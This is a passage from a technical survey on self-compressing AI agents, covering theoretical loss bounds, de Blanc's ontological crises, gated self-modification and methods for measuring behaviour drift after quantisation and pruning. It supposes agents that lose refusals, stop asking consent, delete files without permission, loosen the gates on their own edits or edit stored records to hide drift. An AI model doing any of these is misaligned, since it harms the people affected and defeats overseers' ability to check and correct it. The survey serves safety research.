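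The limit for faulty choice is also an average over what might happen, and the loss in a rare case can be much larger. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's first observation is either common or very rare, and the agent can replace itself with a version that acts correctly if it sees the common one but always acts wrongly if it sees the rare one. (The paper's wording swaps the two observations, but the example works only this way round.) With the same values of ε and γ, the rare observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and an agent that sees it loses 9 out of a possible 10. An agent could likewise lose its response to a rare emergency through compression and still count as nearly optimal.

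A faulty utility function does less damage over time because an agent that chooses perfectly will protect the function, errors included, for the reasons Omohundro gave. The agent can lose up to 2ε at each step, by overrating a bad action by ε and underrating a good one by ε. The discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether counted from step 1 or step 67. Tětek and colleagues also consider errors in random directions, and give an example in which the expected loss is a quarter of this limit.

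Faulty beliefs do more harm at the same ε because their errors compound within a single plan. If each prediction can be off by 1%, a prediction about the state of the world 50 steps ahead can be off by about 39%. With faulty discounting, the agent may choose a plan that gives high reward for the first few steps and none afterwards. When γ is 0.9, the first six or seven steps carry half the total weight, so the agent could lose most of the reward it might have had, as judged by someone who discounts the future less.

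These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any edit at any step and that nobody outside corrects it, and they don't claim that every such agent would decline this far. With no errors, their result reduces to that of Everitt and colleagues, with the small correction that the guarantee holds with probability 1 rather than in every case.

### Which of these errors compression causes

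Applying Tětek and colleagues' results to compression takes some interpretation, because they do not discuss it. An agent that forgets a drug interaction has a faulty belief. If its idea of harm becomes so coarse that it no longer covers slow liver damage, it has a faulty utility function. If it keeps its facts and goals but gets worse at turning them into actions, its choices are faulty. The quantised models in Kadadekar's study may be examples of this last error, since they still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally but had stopped refusing. Compressing a language model's weights could cause all three errors at once.

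An agent that compares compressed copies on a limited set of tests will sometimes keep one that is slightly worse than the best. This is faulty choice even if the agent's knowledge is perfect, so the limit that grows with time applies. The danger is greatest when the tests are short, because they miss damage that appears only later.

The constant limit of 0.2 for a faulty utility function comes with a condition that repeated compression would break. It applies to an agent whose utility function is wrong by a fixed amount. If memory shortages force the agent to compress its utility function again and again, and each compression adds a new error of up to 0.01, the errors could total 0.1 after ten compressions. The possible loss would then be 2, and it would reach the full 10 after fifty. This is steady growth, much slower than the exponential growth from faulty choice, but the loss no longer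 has a constant limit. (A later section covers experiments with agents that revise themselves many times.)

### When the goal refers to something the agent no longer represents

All of this assumes that the compressed agent can still apply its utility function, but the agent may no longer represent what the function refers to. This is a case of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world consists of. In an ontological crisis, an agent whose goal is defined in one ontology switches to another, in which the goal may have no clear meaning.

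In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a better model, quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. An agent that compresses itself moves to a coarser model, in which it merges states to save memory, and it might merge two states that differ in how well they meet its goal.

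Suppose an agent in a clinic has a model with three states for each patient: waiting, treated with consent, and treated without consent. It can either ask and then treat, or treat without asking. Treatment with consent has a utility of 1, and the other two states have a utility of 0. The agent's sensors show only whether a patient has been treated, and neither action changes anything for a patient who already has been. Merging the two treated states would therefore not reduce the agent's ability to predict what its sensors will show. The compressed model has two states, "waiting" and "treated", and the old utility function assigns no value to "treated".

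De Blanc proposes a way to translate the old function. The agent looks for two maps, one from each new state to a probability distribution over the old states and one in the other direction. With good maps, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should work in reverse, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc scores each mismatch by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and chooses the maps with the smallest total. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to.

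His own test used an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. A program searched from random starting points for the best maps between the two models. The best result from ten runs mapped the right-hand end of the new corridor to the right-hand end of the old one, so the goal survived. Translating a position into the other model and back also nearly recovered the original position.

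The repair works less well in the clinic. "Waiting" has to map to "waiting", or the sensor readings won't match. "Treated" maps to "with consent" with some probability p and to "without consent" with probability 1 − p. The old model makes six predictions, one for each of its three states under each of the two actions, and in three of them the patient ends up treated with consent. In the other three, the patient ends up treated without it. In the new model every action leads to "treated", so all six predictions come back as the same mixture of p and 1 − p. The total mismatch in bits is:

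−3 log₂ p − 3 log₂ (1 − p)

This reaches its minimum of 6 bits when p = ½, so "treated" is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The agent has a well-defined goal again, but it has no reason to ask for consent, because treating a patient scores 0.5 whether or not the agent asks first. If treatment without consent had been worth −3 in the original function, "treated" would be worth −1, and the agent would leave every patient waiting.

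The agent's own record wouldn't help, because the method gives each state and action equal weight regardless of how often it occurs. Even if the agent had asked 999 of 1,000 patients, p would still be ½. Labels don't help either, since de Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the two models. His method can't recover a distinction that the new model lacks, although it can translate one that the new model expresses differently.

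De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what people care about. In the clinic, the readings are the same with and without consent, so a goal defined by them would have left consent out from the start.

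The safest time to check is before the merge, because afterwards the agent no longer has the old model and can't compare merging with not merging. A realistic agent would calculate that it earns 1 per patient if it always asks, but only 0.5 if it merges the states and picks between the two actions at random. It would keep the states separate, using at most one bit per patient, unless it had a very good use for that bit elsewhere.

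### Why capacity also needs an upper limit

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a reason for an agent to limit its growth, even though it might try to avoid the risks of compression by growing whenever it can. The paper describes a "utility-learning tension", a mismatch between the standard an agent uses to approve its edits and the conditions it needs to keep learning.

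In their example, an agent sorts numbers into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labelling of d + 1 different points, so if the agent keeps raising the degree, it will eventually fit its data perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the agent will classify new numbers correctly.

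The general result uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. An agent can learn in the standard sense if, given enough examples, it will very probably do almost as well as the best predictor in its family, however the data are distributed. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the whole set of predictors it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because an agent that holds only one predictor at a time can still fit any labeling of the examples if it can switch to any predictor.

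A fixed memory limit is enough to bound the VC dimension of the predictors an agent can reach. If every version of the agent has to fit into b bits, and the program that reads those bits never changes, there are at most 2^b such predictors, so their VC dimension can't exceed b. But for a model with billions of weights, b is so large that this bound guarantees little with a realistic amount of data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often learn far better than such worst-case results would predict, but they worry that this may not continue for an agent that keeps enlarging itself.

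One proposed rule accepts an edit only if it passes two gates. The first requires the edit to lower the error on held-out examples by more than sampling noise could explain, plus a margin τ. The second requires the new version to stay within a family of predictors fixed in advance, with a capacity suited to the amount of data. Every accepted edit then very probably lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of edits. For example, an agent that starts with an error of 30%, in a family where the lowest possible error is 10%, can make at most ten edits if τ is two percentage points. The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from an unchanging source and that the agent can't edit the gates. An agent that would gain from a blocked edit has a reason to loosen the gate that blocks it.

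The gates protect learning, but they protect a goal only to the extent that the measured error reflects it. The clinic agent's merge would pass both gates if the agent used the saved memory to improve its other predictions, because consent doesn't affect the measured error.

Capacity can also be too small. Wang and colleagues prove that some problems an agent can learn with general-purpose memory become unlearnable if it switches to a small fixed memory, even when the family of predictors has a finite VC dimension. An agent that compresses itself too far may therefore lose the ability to relearn what it discarded.

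Compression may also make an agent harder for people to correct, which matters because a realistic agent will defend whatever goal compression has left it with. A later position paper by Wang and colleagues proposes rejecting any edit that leaves an agent too insensitive to correction. In a small synthetic experiment that they call a toy, they trained one learner up to a fixed limit and another well past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. When both received the same corrections, the first improved by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044, but the reported spread around each figure was more than 0.003, several times the difference between them. The learners differed only in how long they had trained, so the experiment doesn't test whether compression has the same effect.

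## How researchers measure drift after compression

A realistic agent needs to predict how a compressed copy of itself would behave, but nobody can yet do this for a language model by inspecting its weights. Researchers instead run the original and the copy on the same inputs and measure how much the copy's results differ from the original's. A copy can look unchanged by one measure and very different by another.

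### Perplexity and accuracy

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. Because perplexity is an average, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. If the original model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and the compressed copy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, both have a perplexity of 2.5.

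Accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose the original and compressed models answer the same 1,000 questions, and 80 answers go from right to wrong while 75 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.5 percentage points, but 155 answers, or 15.5%, have changed.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, named these changes flips. They treat accuracy and perplexity as measures of capability, and flips as a measure of distance from the original model. To see how much the two kinds of measure differ, they quantised chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with six methods and compared each copy with its 16-bit original. The table gives their results for two of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

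| Method | Llama 2 7B: accuracy change (points) | Flips | Llama 2 70B: accuracy change (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

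Only 8-bit GPTQ left the answers almost unchanged. In the last row, about 32 of the 70B model's answers per 1,000 questions changed from right to wrong, and about 24 changed from wrong to right. Another 24 changed from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't count as a flip. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of the same model scored 0.9 points higher than the original, although 18.3% of its answers had flipped.

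### Answer margins

A compressed model gains nearly as many right answers as it loses. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the answer margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. Quantisation shifts these probabilities slightly, so the top two options are most likely to swap when the margin is small. The 70B model's average margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Accordingly, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed in the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance.

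Most flips therefore happen where the original model had low confidence. If the same is true of an agent's rules, compression will first affect the rules that the agent only just follows. A refusal rate wouldn't show which rules these are, because it counts narrow and firm refusals the same way.

Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the change may not cause visible trouble in use. Counting flips requires a test with clear answers, but it also works for questions about attitudes if the tester records the model's stance instead of a right answer. A later section covers these flips in tests of bias.

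### KL divergence

KL divergence compares all the probabilities a model assigns, so it can detect a shift before any answer changes. If P is the original's distribution over the next token and Q is the copy's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂ (p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes this as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from P with a code designed for Q. Testers average it over many tokens, and it is zero only if the two models agree completely.

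A larger KL divergence does not necessarily mean that the answer has changed, as the two cases in the table show. Each case has two possible answers. The table also gives the total variation, which is the amount of probability that moved from one answer to the other.

| Original | Copy | KL divergence | Total variation | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.053 bits | 0.10 | Same |
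| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.001 bits | 0.02 | Changed |

The first shift has about 46 times the KL divergence of the second, but only the second changes the model's top answer. If the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, the first shift matters more, because it doubles how often the unlikely answer appears. If that answer is "delete the files", a tester who looked only at top answers would miss the change.

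The order of P and Q matters too. *TempQuant* (2026) notes that KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite if the copy gives zero probability to a token the original might use, and KL(Q‖P) becomes infinite if the original gives zero probability to a token the copy might use. Either can happen when a model's settings cut off unlikely tokens. One remedy is to mix a little uniform probability into both distributions. Another is to use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit.

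Rounding errors can also distort the calculation when two models are nearly identical. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For simple distributions, more than 85% of results were off by at least 1% when the true value was about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 10⁻³ in 16-bit. At smaller true values, some results were negative, which is mathematically impossible. Users often replace negative values with zero, but this only hides the error, and many of the wrong values are positive. A reported KL of zero may therefore be a result of imprecise arithmetic.

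### Whether divergence predicts changed answers

Across the models and methods that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU, copies with a higher KL divergence nearly always had more flips (a rank correlation of 0.981). Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked for the exact relation between divergence and flips, using 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 open models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded how often their most likely next tokens differed. Felicio counted every difference, whether or not either token was correct, so the rates aren't comparable with those for exam answers.

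The share of changed tokens was almost equal to the average total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. This holds only as an average, since a lot of probability can move at a single token without changing the top choice. The top choice can't change unless the total variation at that token is at least half the original's margin. In the first row of the table above, the margin is 0.8, so at least 0.4 of the probability would have had to move to change the top choice, and only 0.1 did.

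The share of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, because a small disturbance of size ε moves the margins by about ε but changes the KL by about ε². The ratio of changed tokens to this square root varied more than fourfold between models and texts, mainly because testers average KL over tokens before taking the root. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has 0.25 at four tokens and zero at the rest. Both average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the first would change about five times as many tokens.

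KL figures are safe to compare only between copies of one model tested on the same text. Felicio took pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, and checked how often the copy with the lower KL had changed more tokens. This happened in 0.2% of pairs that shared a model and a text, but in 10.8% of pairs across models and texts. When he ranked copies by total variation instead, the error rate across models and texts was 1.3%. In a later test on computer code, however, total variation overestimated the changes in one new model by about 10%.

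Neither KL divergence nor the share of changed tokens measures how compression affects accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with two methods that gave the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one pruned copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Whether divergence predicts the direction of change

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If V of N answers flip and a fraction f of the flips are improvements, then

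copy's score = original's score + V(2f − 1)/N

In the 1,000-question example, V is 155 and f is 75/155, or about 0.484, which gives the fall of 0.5 points.

They measured both quantities in 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, on tests that included coding, mathematics and following instructions. Across all versions, higher KL divergence was associated with a lower average score, and the rank correlations were −0.72 and −0.86 respectively. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24, and the second was too weak to distinguish from chance. In this group, KL divergence still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55), but not reliably with their direction.

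The groups were small, with 17 and 16 versions. Nikolić and colleagues drew the boundary of each group at a KL value below which the correlation was not significant, so the lack of a significant correlation is partly due to how they chose the groups. They got similar figures when they instead took all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, but any correlation weakens when the scores hardly vary.

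Helcig and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. In their quantised models, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as KL rose, even among copies close to the original. They use this line to set a limit on KL. If a 4-bit copy has a KL of 0.02 and keeps 98% of the original's accuracy, a copy that has to keep 99% can have a KL of about 0.01. The results may be compatible, because Helcig and colleagues compared averages across a wide range of compression, while Nikolić and colleagues tried to rank copies whose scores differed by little more than noise.

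For an agent's values, the direction of drift usually matters more than its size. A KL divergence of 0.05 doesn't show whether the copy has become more or less careful with people's data.

### When a copy counts as unchanged

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, note that even an uncompressed model can give different answers to the same question on different hardware, or when the computer processes the question in a different batch. This happens even with random word choice switched off, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Some flips would therefore have happened without compression, a point they criticise Dutta and colleagues for missing. For a fair comparison, researchers need to run the original model twice and count the flips between the two runs.

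Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, a 1947 procedure for comparing two sets of results on the same items. It counts only the questions that the original or the copy, but not both, answers correctly, and estimates how often luck alone would produce at least as many losses. If the copy loses 80 correct answers and gains 75, that probability is about 37%, so there is no good evidence that the copy is worse. If it loses five and gains none, the probability is only 3%, although accuracy falls by 0.5 points in both cases. The test can detect small changes. When the researchers quantised part of the working memory and calculations of Llama-3.1 8B, average accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and the probability of this happening by luck was about 1 in 59,000.

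Because this test only compares losses with gains, a copy can pass it and still have drifted a long way. If compression made an agent start deleting files without permission in 80 situations and stop doing so in 80 others, the losses and gains would balance. To detect the drift, a tester has to count all 160 changes and compare that total with the number of changes between two runs of the original.

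The overlap is one minus the total variation, so Helcig and colleagues' stricter standard of 99% overlap limits the total variation to 1%. This standard excludes some copies that do very well on benchmarks. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, made with the QTIP method, kept 99.9% of the original's accuracy but had an overlap of only 95.4%. Copies that meet only the accuracy standard can also differ from the original in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. One such copy of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.2% more reasoning text on GSM8K than the original, while a copy built to the stricter standard wrote no more than the original.

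Helcig and colleagues checked that stricter copy more closely by feeding it 6,531 tokens of the original's answers. Its top choice was the same for 98.1% of them, and the team judged the rest to be small changes of wording. But when an agent writes its own text, each different word can affect the words that follow. If two models agreed on each token with an independent probability of 99%, they would produce the same 100-token reply only 37% of the time. Felicio found that disagreements tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher. Most of the different replies would be harmless, but a one-word difference in a command could change which file an agent deletes.

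### Value and safety tests

These general measures don't show which behaviour has changed, so testers use sets of questions or tasks about a particular value or rule. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks, each of which puts two values in conflict. An agent works through a task in a simulated environment with tools, and a language model scores its actions from 0 to 2 on a list of criteria for each value. Psychologists checked the tasks and the criteria.

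Two results from Dong and colleagues are relevant to measuring drift after compression, although they did not test compressed models. When they put the same conflicts to a model as multiple-choice questions and as tasks for an agent, it favoured different values. A questionnaire could therefore miss drift in what an agent does. They also found that 14 models from ten families had average scores between 5.94 and 6.27 on a set of moral values, so a compressed copy could change its priorities considerably and still have a normal average. Comparing the original and the copy task by task would reveal more.

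A test battery can detect only what its designers thought to include, and automated scoring can be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 often explained its reasoning on MMLU when told to give only a letter. The scoring software couldn't find the letter and marked the answer wrong, even for the uncompressed model. Dutta and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored the conversations of a quantised Llama 2 13B at 6.86 out of 10 and those of the original at 6.52, although the quantised model did slightly worse on MMLU. They attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's judgements.

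False alarms obscure changes in behaviour most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies. If compression doubles the true violation rate from 0.5% to 1%, the measured rate rises only from about 2.4% to 2.9%, an increase of less than a fifth. Researchers could correct for this if the judge's error rates were the same for both models, but they may differ. Dutta and colleagues noticed that their 4-bit model rambled more, and a judge might treat rambling replies differently. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model separately, including replies that the judge passed.

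### Sample size for rare failures

Even with a perfect judge, a test needs enough trials to detect rare violations. If an agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of cases, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 27 trials and a true rate of 10.5%, this probability is 5%, so a tester who sees no violations in 27 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 10.5%.

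To bring that limit down to 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a violation, and to bring it down to 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. An agent that acts 1,000 times a day could pass the longer test and still break the rule about once a day. Showing that compression has made a rare failure more common takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a tester needs about 18,500 trials of each version, if the trials are independent and the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

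Trials also have to resemble the situations that matter. Repeating one prompt 3,000 times gives good evidence about that prompt but very little about others. When the model's probabilities are available, margins and KL divergence can help because they may show that a forbidden action has become more likely before it appears in a sample.

### Comparing internal representations

A tester with access to a model's internal activity can look for changes that do not yet show in its answers. The usual method is to give the original and compressed models the same input, record each model's vector at some layer, and calculate the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Kadadekar's figures above 0.97, from models that had stopped refusing, are cosine similarities of this kind.

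A high cosine similarity can be misleading. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.97 are 14 degrees apart, and if they have equal length, the difference between them is about a quarter as long as either one. Even a small change can matter a great deal if a later layer depends on what changed. Researchers can use the comparison to check whether the model still represents a distinction, but they need to test its behaviour to learn whether it still acts on that distinction.

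The method suits quantisation better than distillation because a quantised copy has the same layers as the original, so each number has a counterpart. A distilled student may have fewer layers and shorter vectors, in which case the tester has to make a less direct comparison, such as checking whether both models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.

### The original or the previous version

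When an agent compresses itself repeatedly, researchers may have more than one earlier version to compare it with. Comparing each version with the one before shows which revision caused a change, and it may be the only option if the agent has overwritten everything older. But small changes can each pass this check and still add up to a large one. If a revision passes as long as it lowers a rule-following rate by no more than half a point, ten passing revisions could lower the rate by five points.

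KL divergence makes this problem worse, because it shrinks with the square of the change. Suppose the probability that an agent asks for permission falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in ten equal steps. The KL divergences of the steps add up to about 0.006 bits, while the divergence between the first version and the last is 0.053 bits, nine times as much. Each step is also small enough for the rounding errors that Yang and colleagues found in 16-bit arithmetic to matter. Total variation doesn't have this weakness, since ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, the same as the direct comparison. (A later section covers repeated revision, including whether KL divergence predicts forgetting.)

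Comparing an agent with its original version catches slow drift, but it also counts changes that the agent or its developers wanted, such as a new skill. One way around this is to check rules that should never change against the original, and everything else against the previous version. The original and the compressed copy must also run on the same software and hardware, or the comparison will include differences that compression didn't cause.

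Keeping the original's weights takes up the memory that compression was meant to save. Keeping its answers to a fixed set of prompts takes less space. Nikolić and colleagues calculate that the full probabilities for one token of Qwen3.6 take about 485 kilobytes, while a record of the 60 most likely tokens takes 480 bytes. At that size, a record covering a million tokens takes less than half a gigabyte. The record is useful only for those prompts, so if someone later thinks of a new way in which the agent might have changed, they can no longer test the original for comparison. An agent that could edit the record could also hide its own drift, so someone else should store the record.

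## What quantised and pruned models can no longer do

An agent that has to shrink its weights can quantise or prune them. Storing each weight in 4 bits usually does much less harm than removing half the weights, and it saves more space. Both methods tend to damage multi-step reasoning more than performance on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Recent studies disagree about whether rare knowledge disappears before common knowledge.

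### Rounding the weights

Take a group of three weights, 0.70, 0.12 and 0.03, and a grid of whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fits into 4 bits. The largest weight has to fit on the grid, so the step size is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. Quantisation then works as follows:

1. Divide each weight by the step size, which gives 7, 1.2 and 0.3.
2. Round each result to the nearest whole number, which gives 7, 1 and 0.
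3. Store these numbers, along with one step size for the whole group.
4. When the model runs, multiply the numbers by the step size to get 0.7, 0.1 and 0.

The largest weight is unchanged, the middle one loses a sixth of its value, and the smallest becomes zero. If the group also contained a weight of 2.1, the step size would be 0.3 and the three weights would become 0.6, 0 and 0. One large weight can therefore cause several small ones to be rounded to zero, which is a reason to keep groups small. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 128 weights for most of its quantised models. Storing a 16-bit step size for each of these groups adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

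The position of the grid also affects how much a model loses. The 4-bit grid in the first section fitted its weights exactly, from −0.8 to 1.2, with values 0.133 apart. A grid centred on zero would have to run from −1.2 to 1.2, with values 0.16 apart, and those below −0.8 would be wasted. Helcig and colleagues show that the average squared error grows with the square of the spacing, so it is 44% larger for the centred grid. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B kept 88.4% of the original's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with the fitted grid and 82.5% with the centred grid. The centred grid also changed up to three times as many of the tokens the original had been most confident about.

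### Choosing the errors that matter least

A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results, so the effect of a rounding error depends on the input. With inputs of 1, 2 and 4, the original weights of 0.70, 0.12 and 0.03 give 0.70 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 1.06. The rounded weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0 give 0.7 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.9, an error of 0.16. Rounding the second weight up to 0.2 instead gives 1.1, an error of only 0.04, even though 0.1 is closer to the original weight.

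Calibration-based methods run a small sample of text through the model, record the inputs that reach each layer, and choose stored values that keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones. GPTQ is designed to reproduce the outputs directly, while AWQ protects the weights that affect them most. The same stored values must work for thousands of different inputs, so their errors never cancel completely.

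The calibration sample determines which inputs compression is tuned to. Von Rad and colleagues quantised Qwen-2.5-7B with AWQ, calibrating on mathematics and science questions instead of the default text. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 79.6% to 54.7%. Its score on mathematical word problems did not improve (84.5%, compared with 86.6% with the default text).

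### Removing weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, so of the three weights above it would remove 0.03 first. Wanda, an activation-aware method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. With typical inputs of 1, 1 and 10, the products are 0.70, 0.12 and 0.30, so Wanda would remove 0.12 and keep 0.03. Like Wanda, SparseGPT uses a calibration sample, but it also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it removes.

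These methods can remove weights from anywhere in a layer. Chips can skip the removed weights more easily if they follow a pattern, as in 2:4 pruning, which keeps two of every four consecutive weights. Structured pruning removes whole parts of the network. ShortGPT, for example, drops the layers whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as their inputs, since those layers seem to contribute least.

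Pruning a given share of a model's weights saves a smaller share of its memory. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights set to zero took up 14.96 gigabytes, the same as the original, because the file stored the zeros too. The 4-bit copies took up 5.40 gigabytes. A better file format could skip the zeros, but it would have to record where they were. With a one-bit marker for every weight and 16 bits for each nonzero weight, the average would be 9 bits per weight, more than twice as many as 4-bit quantisation uses.

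### Which abilities decline

The table gives von Rad and colleagues' results for two models, as percentages of each original model's score. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice exams and commonsense questions. The reasoning tests are GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice questions on advanced science). Instruction following is the share of prompts on which the model met the stated requirements.

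| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Qwen-2.5-7B: knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 100 | 87 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 | 81 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 91 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97 | 88 | 96 | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 86 | 48 | 88 | 93 | 76 | 69 |
| Wanda, half removed | 84 | 40 | 73 | 90 | 79 | 84 |
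| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68 | 30 | 52 | 85 | 47 | 73 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61 | 31 | 44 | 83 | 51 | 71 |

The 2:4 pattern removes as many weights as unrestricted pruning but does more damage, because it sometimes has to remove an important weight and keep an unimportant one.

The knowledge scores overstate what the pruned models retain, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. The 2:4 Wanda copy of Llama scored 27.6% on MMLU, compared with 61.4% for the original and 25% for guessing. It kept 45% of the original's raw score but had lost nearly everything the exam measures. For the copy with half its weights removed by Wanda, subtracting the chance score from each knowledge test lowers the share of knowledge retained from 84% to about 72%. That copy's reasoning score is also inflated, because it did no better than chance on GPQA-Diamond. It kept only 25% on the two mathematics tests,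 where it had to produce an answer, so reasoning still suffers much more than knowledge after the correction.

The figures for instruction following are less certain because they come from 300 prompts, and even the original Llama passed only 28% of them. The 95% confidence interval for Wanda's 73% runs from 52% to 94%, so it is unclear whether instruction following declined more than knowledge at that level. The losses under 2:4 pruning of Llama are too large to be explained by sampling error.

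Reasoning probably suffers partly because errors accumulate over many steps. But part of the loss in pruned models comes from the calibration text. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on mathematics and science questions instead of web text, the pruned Llama's score rose from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 48.3% to 56.9% on MMLU. The unpruned model scored 76.8% on GSM8K. The new calibration text included GSM8K training problems, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

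Von Rad and colleagues also suspect that the way developers test compression methods contributes to the loss of reasoning ability. Developers usually use knowledge tests, so the methods that became popular are the ones that do well on them. If developers had selected methods by their effect on long calculations, reasoning might have survived compression better, and another ability might have suffered instead.

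### Lost facts and confidence

Recalling a fact is harder than picking it from a list, and compression appears to impair recall more. Wu and colleagues asked three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and many compressed copies of each, to answer factual questions without options. They counted a reply as right if it contained an accepted answer. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions the original had answered correctly. The figure was 55% for a copy with half its weights removed by Wanda and 72% for a 2:4 Wanda copy. These figures leave out the questions that changed from wrong to right, so they overstate the fall in accuracy. They still suggest that the term "knowledge" in the table above overstates what the compressed models can recall.

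The damage at a given number of bits depends heavily on the quantisation method. At 2 bits per weight, the GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant copies of Llama answered fewer than 2% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for the original. The AQLM copy, whose weights are encoded in groups of eight instead of one at a time, answered 12% correctly. This fits the general result that encoding values together takes fewer bits than encoding them separately.

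An agent might be able to notice its losses if it assigns lower probabilities to the answers it now gets wrong. To test this, Wu and colleagues measured confidence as an average probability for the tokens in each answer, rescaled using a fifth of the questions so that answers with a confidence of 0.6 would be right about 60% of the time. In the 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama, the median confidence in newly wrong answers was 0.50 for the least popular subjects and 0.60 for the most popular.

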